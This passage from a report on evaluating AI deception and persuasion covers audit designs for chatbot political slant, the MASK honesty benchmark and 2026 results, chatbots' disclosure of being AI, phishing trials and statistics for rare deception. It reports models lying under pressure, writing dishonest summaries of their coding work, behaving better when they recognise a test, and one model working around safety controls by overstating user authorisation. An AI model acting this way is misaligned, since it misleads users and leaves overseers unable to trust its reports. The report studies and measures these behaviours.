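That conclusion is reasonable for chatbots that wait for a subject to come up, but the experiment does not separate several of the factors in the formula. The hidden persuasion may have had little effect because people seldom discussed the policy, because hidden arguments are less persuasive than open ones, or because early effects had faded by the end. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. The experiment also covered only one policy. A chatbot that raised political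 subjects itself might have a larger effect, unless users noticed and stopped using it.

| Design | Exposure | Engagement | Effect per conversation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid laboratory study | Set by researchers | Paid for | Measured well | Measured only if researchers follow up |
| Invitation to Reddit users | Set by researchers | Measured (12% agreed) | Measured for volunteers | Four weeks of behaviour |
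| Covert Reddit comments | Set by researchers | Not reported | Deltas, without a randomised human comparison | Not measured |
| Eight weeks of chatbot use | Depends on how often the subject comes up | Part of the overall result | Not separated from exposure | Part of the overall result |
| Campaign records | Measured | Measured | Unknown without a control group | Usually unknown |

No single design measures all four factors well. A campaign could come close by randomly choosing which voters to text, then having a pollster survey both groups shortly before the election without mentioning the texts. Comparing everyone it tried to text with everyone it did not would give the overall effect, including people who ignored the messages. But if opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting an average shift of 0.07 points would take almost three million survey responses in each group.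 Researchers would do better to estimate the factors separately, or to first send a text asking only whether the voter is willing to chat, and then randomise among those who say yes.

### Auditing a chatbot's political slant

Getting people to see and engage with a chatbot is less of an obstacle when voters start the conversation. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans ask AI for election information, and that chatbots have made factual errors about voting and recommended candidates. An audit study could test whether a deployed chatbot gives different advice to different kinds of people.

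Suppose two new users ask which Senate candidate would do more to lower the cost of health care. Their messages are identical, except that one mentions going to church every Sunday and the other mentions going running every Sunday. Neither fact is relevant to the question, but the chatbot might infer the users' politics from them and tell each user what they seem to want to hear. Researchers would send such pairs through the public app, using a separate account for each user so that one conversation could not influence the next.

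Graders would then read each answer, with any mention of church or running removed, and record which candidate it favours, if any. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, the chatbot favours the Republican only in its answer to the churchgoer in 60 pairs, and only in its answer to the runner in 30. The gap is 3 percentage points, and McNemar's test gives a z of 3.2, which is clear evidence of different treatment. The researchers should also send placebo pairs, in which both users go running, and spread the test over many electoral races and issues.

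Comparing matched users can't reveal a slant that appears in every user's answers, such as recommending the Republican to all 2,000. To test for that, researchers could describe two invented candidates with different policies and swap the party labels between them. If the chatbot chooses the same policies more often under one party's label, it is responding to the label. This test would not detect a preference for the policies themselves, which is harder to call a bias because there may be good reasons for it.

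Such an audit measures what the chatbot tells people, not whether they believe it. To measure the effect on voters, researchers could recruit people who already ask chatbots about politics and randomly give some of them a version that declines to recommend candidates. Participants would know they were in a study, but they would choose when to ask and what to ask.

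## Field tests and laboratory evaluations of deception

A chatbot can mislead the person using it, or someone can use a model to write a message that misleads other people. A model that writes a fraudulent email on request has been honest with the person who asked for it, and the number of people the email fools depends on its readers as well as on the model. Researchers therefore use different tests for a model's honesty and its ability to fool people.

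### Telling a lie from a mistake

A model that gives a false answer may be lying, or it may be wrong about the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by questioning a model with and without a reason to lie. The benchmark is a fixed set of about 1,500 test tasks, each built around a fact that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

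The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. When the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief, B. They also give the model a reason to say something else, for example by asking for a press statement that the true figure would spoil. Let S be what the model says under that pressure, and T the truth. Then

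the model lies if S ≠ B

the model is mistaken if B ≠ T

A model has lied if it gives the poverty rate as 11.4% in answer to the neutral questions but writes 4% in the press statement, whereas a model that always gives 4% is mistaken but honest.

In early 2025, lie rates for ten leading models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

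The honesty score is the share of tasks on which the model does not lie, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model gave an openly honest answer more than 46% of the time. At least 27 points of its score must therefore come from tasks where it evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief. Another model grades the responses, and it agreed with human graders on 86.4% of a sample of 150. That agreement is high enough to distinguish Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied 26.6% of the time, from Grok 2, but not from Llama 3.1 405B, which lied 28.0% of the time.

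MASK also assumes an intent to mislead instead of measuring it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In one, the user asks for disinformation, and in another, the user asks the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. A model that lies in these cases is giving the user what they asked for, so the lie rate partly measures how willing a model is to help deceive someone else. The benchmark does not count misleading omissions.

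### Honesty results from 2026

Newer models lie much less on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the improvement could come from training on the test, since two thirds of the tasks are public. Ren and colleagues kept the other 500 private to check for this.

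Honesty has not improved with every model release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower honesty rate on 904 public MASK tasks than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 complied more often with hidden instructions to claim that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning described the claims as false but the requests as "low-harm".

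Yet the same model did somewhat better than its predecessors when Anthropic looked for unprompted dishonesty. In about 4,100 automated investigations, other models put it through staged conversations and tasks. It was less likely to claim it had finished work when it had not, or to misreport what a file or a user had said. The two results are compatible, because MASK tests whether a model resists pressure to lie and this part of the audit tests whether it misleads people unprompted. The first matters more to a company that writes its own instructions for a chatbot, and the second to a programmer who relies on the model's reports. The audit may overstate the model's honesty if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts, Anthropic linked a choice the model made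 to awareness of being tested.

Models have differed widely in how honestly they report on their coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of its work 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time.

Independent researchers have found that a model's honesty depends heavily on the task. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software work and measured what it calls active and passive deception. Claude Opus 4.8 had rates of 3.3% and 0%, respectively, while GPT-5.5 had rates of 2.5% and 44.2%. A buyer who saw only the active deception rates would have thought the two models about equally honest.

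*DecepEval* (2026) uses a design closer to an audit study. It tests nine models in 28 professional scenarios, using pairs of tasks in which one task is neutral and the other includes an inducement to deceive. The inducements increased deception in every model, and some models that seemed relatively honest on the neutral tasks became more deceptive than others. The benchmark cannot measure how often deployed systems encounter such inducements.

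### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

Researchers can run a similar test in the field by having a test customer ask a deployed chatbot a question whose true answer the researchers already know. The simplest question is whether the customer is talking to an AI. The European Union's AI Act and a California law both require disclosure in some settings, so a false answer could also be unlawful.

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated products. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a machine. People asked directly in only 31% of the 3,152 messages. In others, they suggested a video call or asked whether the speaker was married. The researchers then put the direct questions to models that were playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent and had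 no instruction to hide or reveal what they were. The share of answers disclosing that the model was an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across 17 text models and from 10% to 57% across six speech models. It was 13% for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5.1.

Question wording explained more of the variation in text answers (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). A tester who always types "Are you a bot?" could therefore get a misleading rate, however many times they ask.

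Operators can also change whether a model discloses that it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six older text models. When told to be a helpful assistant, most of them disclosed almost every time. When they were instead given a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% in most models. When they were also told never to say they were AI, it fell below 1.5% in every model. If a company's chatbot tells a test customer that it is human, that is good evidence that the product deceives people, but it doesn't show whether the model or the company is responsible.

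### Questions about votes and purchases

Tests of live chatbots have mostly measured factual errors. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers asked seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search results, questions that voters ask. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information roughly one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

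Claude models do well on MASK but poorly here, which can happen because MASK tests for lying rather than error. A chatbot that consistently gives last year's deadline by mistake would score as honest on MASK, but the voter would miss the deadline just as if the chatbot had lied.

Shopping tests have the same limitation. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky websites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned the shopper against it. The sites probably deceived the chatbots too.

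Product.ai, a startup that checks claims about products, asked four services the same 220 shopping questions five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a factual conflict that recurred. A conflict does not show which answer is wrong, and two different prices can both be right if they come from different shops. The company also benefits if people distrust chatbots.

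These tests come from companies and a nonprofit. Regulators and consumer bodies do not appear to have published a similar test of whether chatbots knowingly mislead customers.

Testers could get some evidence of intent by checking whether a chatbot's errors favor the company. Suppose a gym's contract allows cancellation within 14 days. One tester asks the gym's chatbot about the rule before joining, and another asks as a member who wants to leave. Across 1,000 such pairs, the chatbot overstates the period only to the prospective member in 40 pairs and only to the existing member in 10. McNemar's test gives a z of 4.2, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. If the chatbot simply had the rule wrong, it should overstate the period about equally often to each. The pattern would still not prove a lie, since the chatbot might be retrieving a sales page for one customer and the contract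 for the other. But it would give a regulator good reason to ask for the chatbot's instructions.

### Phishing trials

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information, so researchers can directly measure whether AI-written text fools people by counting the clicks. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that followed an expert method and with ordinary phishing emails from online databases. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) made a similar comparison with newer models. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails inside an educational organisation.

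| Trial | Clicks on AI-written emails | Clicks on human-written emails | Clicks on control emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 participants, 2023 | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Personalised emails, 2024 | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Educational organisation, 2024 | 12.7% | 10.1% | No control group |

In the 2023 trial, combining GPT-4 with the expert method produced click rates of 43% to 81%. In the personalised trial, human help raised the AI's rate only from 54% to 56%. AI seems to have caught up with the experts between the two trials, but the evidence for a trend is weak. If the 112 participants in 2023 were split evenly among the four kinds of email, each group had 28 people, and a 40% click rate would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

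In the organisation's larger trial, recipients clicked on 87 of 684 AI-written emails and 71 of 702 human-written ones, a difference of 2.6 percentage points (95% interval about −0.7 to 6.0). This result is consistent with equal performance, but also with a lead of several points for the AI. Recipients entered data after 5.1% of the AI-written emails and 3.6% of the human-written ones. Entering data is better evidence that the email fooled someone, since people may click out of curiosity, but this difference could also be due to chance.

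AI-written emails had click rates of 54% in one trial and 13% in another, but the emails, the recipients and the degree of personalisation all differed. The click rate from one trial is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another population. Comparing AI-written with human-written emails within each trial is more informative, although "human-written" covers a wide range of skill. All three trials predate today's models, so their results may understate what AI can do now.

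Laboratory versions ask people what they would do. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people judged text messages tailored to them. They said they would click on 28.0% of the messages written by GPT-4 and 21.3% of those written by students. The interval for the difference ran from 2.9 points higher for the students to 16.3 points higher for GPT-4. Like other laboratory participants, these people probably paid closer attention than they would when clearing an inbox.

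Some developers replace the human targets with simulated ones. When an unrestricted version of Mythos 5.1 ran staged influence campaigns, its score fell in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. A model that is good at fooling other models may be less good at fooling people. Measuring replies or clicks from real people avoids that problem, but, as with replies to the GPT-3 letters that passed as constituent mail, a response does not prove that the reader believed the message.

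### Comparing the designs

| | Honesty benchmark | Test customers | Phishing trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the truth | Researchers know the fact and the model's neutral answer | Researchers know the fact but seldom what the model represents as true | Researchers know which emails are fake |
| Realism | Staged prompts | Real product, invented customer | Real inbox, invented sender |
| Evidence of intent | The model contradicts its neutral answer | Weak, unless errors follow the company's interests | None about the model, which follows the researchers' request |
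| Rare events | Thousands of tests, on chosen prompts | Often only hundreds of contacts | Less of a problem, because clicks are common |
| Repeatability | High while the same model remains available | The company can change the product at any time | People learn from the first email |

### Why a few hundred contacts miss rare deception

Suppose a test customer contacts a chatbot 300 times and it never lies. If it lies in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no lies in n contacts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

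(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an audit finds no deception in n contacts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the deception rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 contacts, the limit is about 1%. For a product with a million conversations a day, deception could therefore occur in up to 10,000 of them.

| Contacts, with no lie found | Highest plausible rate | Chance of finding a lie if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
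|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

If the chatbot lies once in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 300 contacts will contain no lies about three times out of four. A study comparing two chatbots would need about 23,500 contacts with each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000.

The same limit applies to the 0% that Claude Opus 4.8 scored for passive deception in *SWE-DeceptionBench*. The published percentages are consistent with 120 tests of each kind per model. If that was the number, the true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be as high as 2.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states more generally that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

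As in audits of models, repeating a question adds little information. If the 300 contacts are ten questions asked 30 times each, and the chatbot nearly always answers a given question the same way, they count as only about ten contacts. The study could then miss a lie that the chatbot tells in response to as many as 26% of customers' questions.

Grading errors also matter more when lies are rare. Suppose a grader catches every lie but wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a lie, the grader will flag about three lies and 30 honest answers in 3,000 conversations, and someone will have to read all 33 to find the lies.

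Developers can search far more conversations than outsiders can. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. At a rate of 0.01%, an outside tester would need about 30,000 contacts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Researchers with fewer contacts can estimate a rare behaviour in two parts:

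overall rate = share of conversations with pressure to lie × lie rate under pressure + share without pressure × lie rate without pressure

Suppose a developer's records show that 1% of real conversations put the model under pressure to lie, and that it lies in 10% of laboratory tests with similar pressure. Lies under pressure would then occur in 0.1% of all conversations. With 300 laboratory tests, the 10% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the true figure is probably between 0.07% and 0.13%. This estimate holds only if the laboratory pressure resembles the pressure in real conversations. Lies told without pressure can matter too, because conversations without pressure are so much more common. A lie rate of 0.1% in those would roughly double the overall rate, and 300 neutral tests would probably not reveal it.
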